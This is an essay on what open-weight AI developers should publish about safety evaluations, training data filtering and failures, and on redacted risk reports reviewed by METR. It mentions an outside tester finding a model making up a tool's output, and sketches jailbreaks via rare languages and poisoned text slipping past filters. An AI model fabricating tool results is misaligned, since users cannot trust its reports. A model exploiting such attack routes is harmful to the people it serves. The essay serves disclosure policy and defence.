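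A capability score can help attackers choose a model or draw their attention to an ability they had not thought of, though it doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack. The score matters less for hacking, because an attacker can download several models and test which one breaks into a practice machine. It matters more in biology, because a novice can't tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus are right and would gain something from reading that experts had found them accurate.

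A score that helps attackers can also warn governments and DNA suppliers, although the warning adds nothing if they already know about the danger. There is a good case for publishing overall scores, including those of modified copies of the model, while withholding which steps of a weapons task the model gets right.

A detailed account of a failure may contain everything an attacker needs, including the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the model's answers. The costly biology texts that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks would save an attacker far more work than the resulting score would. But many failures mainly affect the model's own users. For example, an outside tester found that Apertus could make up the output of a tool it had called. A full account of that fault would have helped users and been of little use to attackers.

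### What training methods give away

Supporters of fuller disclosure also want developers to explain how they trained a model. Zingg and colleagues reviewed research on how this information can help attackers. Models are often easier to jailbreak in languages that were rare in their training data. An attacker with access to the data can see which languages are rare and which ones the safety training covers poorly. In the earlier example, the attacker could have chosen Swahili even if the developer had never mentioned it.

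An attacker who knows how a developer filters its training data can write poisoned text that gets past the filter. Zingg and colleagues find this especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public. This mostly endangers the developer's next model, since the published one has finished training.

Even a published defence can help attackers. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that people could learn to detect such articles. When the team discarded the articles its own detector flagged, the remaining fakes were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

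Openness about training also has security benefits. Reviewers can find malicious code in the files that load a model or its data, and regulators can check whether the developer took enough care to remove hazardous material. Zingg and colleagues think openness about jailbreaks helps attackers more than defenders, because repairs are expensive and attackers can keep using the old version. They are less sure how publishing training methods affects poisoning, and they call for research to measure how much risk each published part adds.

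Until someone has measured it, a developer could describe what kinds of material it removed and roughly how much, without publishing the exact keywords or the classifier. Downstream developers would learn what the model is likely to lack, while a poisoner would still have to guess the exact filtering rule.

### Dividing the information among readers

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both let a developer publish less than it knows. But a confidential version is a check on the developer only if somebody outside the company reads it, and nobody outside DeepSeek reads the safety margin it records internally.

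McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving hazardous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body instead. The statement could be short: "We read the full biology results and repeated two of the five tests. The public summary describes them fairly." Their checklist normally asks for a sample test question with the model's response, and for the techniques testers used to elicit the model's best performance. In biology, both could be hazardous, so the statement would replace them.

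Evaluators can learn more by testing the model themselves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model prompts, and they receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal values and receive substantial information. At the highest, they can examine all the internals, fine-tune the model and read comprehensive information about it. Evaluators with too little access may miss a dangerous ability.

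Companies worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, steal weights or learn how to get round safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where evaluators read documents on site, would address most of these risks. The worry about trade secrets is also weaker for an open release. A developer about to publish a model's weights has to protect them until release, but has little reason to hide the model's design from evaluators.

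Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. The longest evaluations in their classification take more than 20 working days.

Delaying publication makes sense if defences will improve in the meantime. A software maker uses the delay to write a fix. With an open-weight model, other companies may be able to use the delay, because attacks developed with access to one model's weights sometimes work on unrelated models too. Someone who finds such an attack could first tell the companies that host those other models, so they can block it. If no defence is on the way, a delay only keeps downstream developers uninformed for longer.

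### The cost of withholding evidence

Readers of a redacted report may trust the developer too much. The clearest recent example concerns Anthropic's closed models, which the company hosts or uses internally, so it is evidence about how redaction works but not about how developers of open-weight models behave.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low. METR reviewed that part of the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than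 the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. About two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check the main conclusion themselves, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out.

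An accurate summary can also hide doubt. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's report said AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was just below twofold, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

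METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Such a statement can be reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also promised to publish an update if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion. An evaluator of an open release could offer readers both protections without revealing anything hazardous.

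An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator with a legal right to the full report, such as the EU's AI Office, doesn't have this problem. It could also reject redactions that protect the company's reputation rather than the public.

Withheld evidence matters more for an open release because the developer can't improve the monitoring of copies on other people's machines. Anthropic, by contrast, can still improve its monitoring after reading METR's review.

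### What to publish, and when

The developer can safely publish most of what downstream developers need. The hardest cases are details that help defenders and attackers about equally.

| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, limitations, and which tests the developer ran or skipped | Everyone |
| Whether refusals survived tampering, and roughly what it cost to remove them | Everyone |
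| Overall scores of modified copies | Everyone, with weapons results in broad terms |
| Exact filtering rules, and weak points such as particular languages | Contested: evaluators first, then the public if defenders would gain more |
| Working attacks, weapons-related training data and hazardous answers | Only vetted evaluators and regulators who need them |

Whether publishing a contested detail is dangerous often depends on when the developer finds it. Before release, attackers don't have the files and the developer can still change them. In the Swahili example, the developer could add safety training in Swahili, which can reduce this kind of weakness, according to Zingg and colleagues. It could then retest the model and publish both results, because it would never have released the weaker version. After release, the same training would protect only people who installed the new version,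 and publishing both results would direct attackers to the old one.

The confidential report therefore has to reach evaluators while the developer is still willing to change the model or postpone the release. In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how long they had to interpret the test results before deployment. If they had two days, readers can assume the tests had little chance of influencing the decision to deploy.

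People will still discover some weaknesses after release. If a flaw endangers the people who run the model, the developer should usually publish the details quickly so they can protect themselves. If it endangers others, the developer can replace the files, issue a general warning and privately alert those who can defend against the attack, such as hosting companies or DNA suppliers. It should then withhold the method only while those defenders are using the time to prepare.
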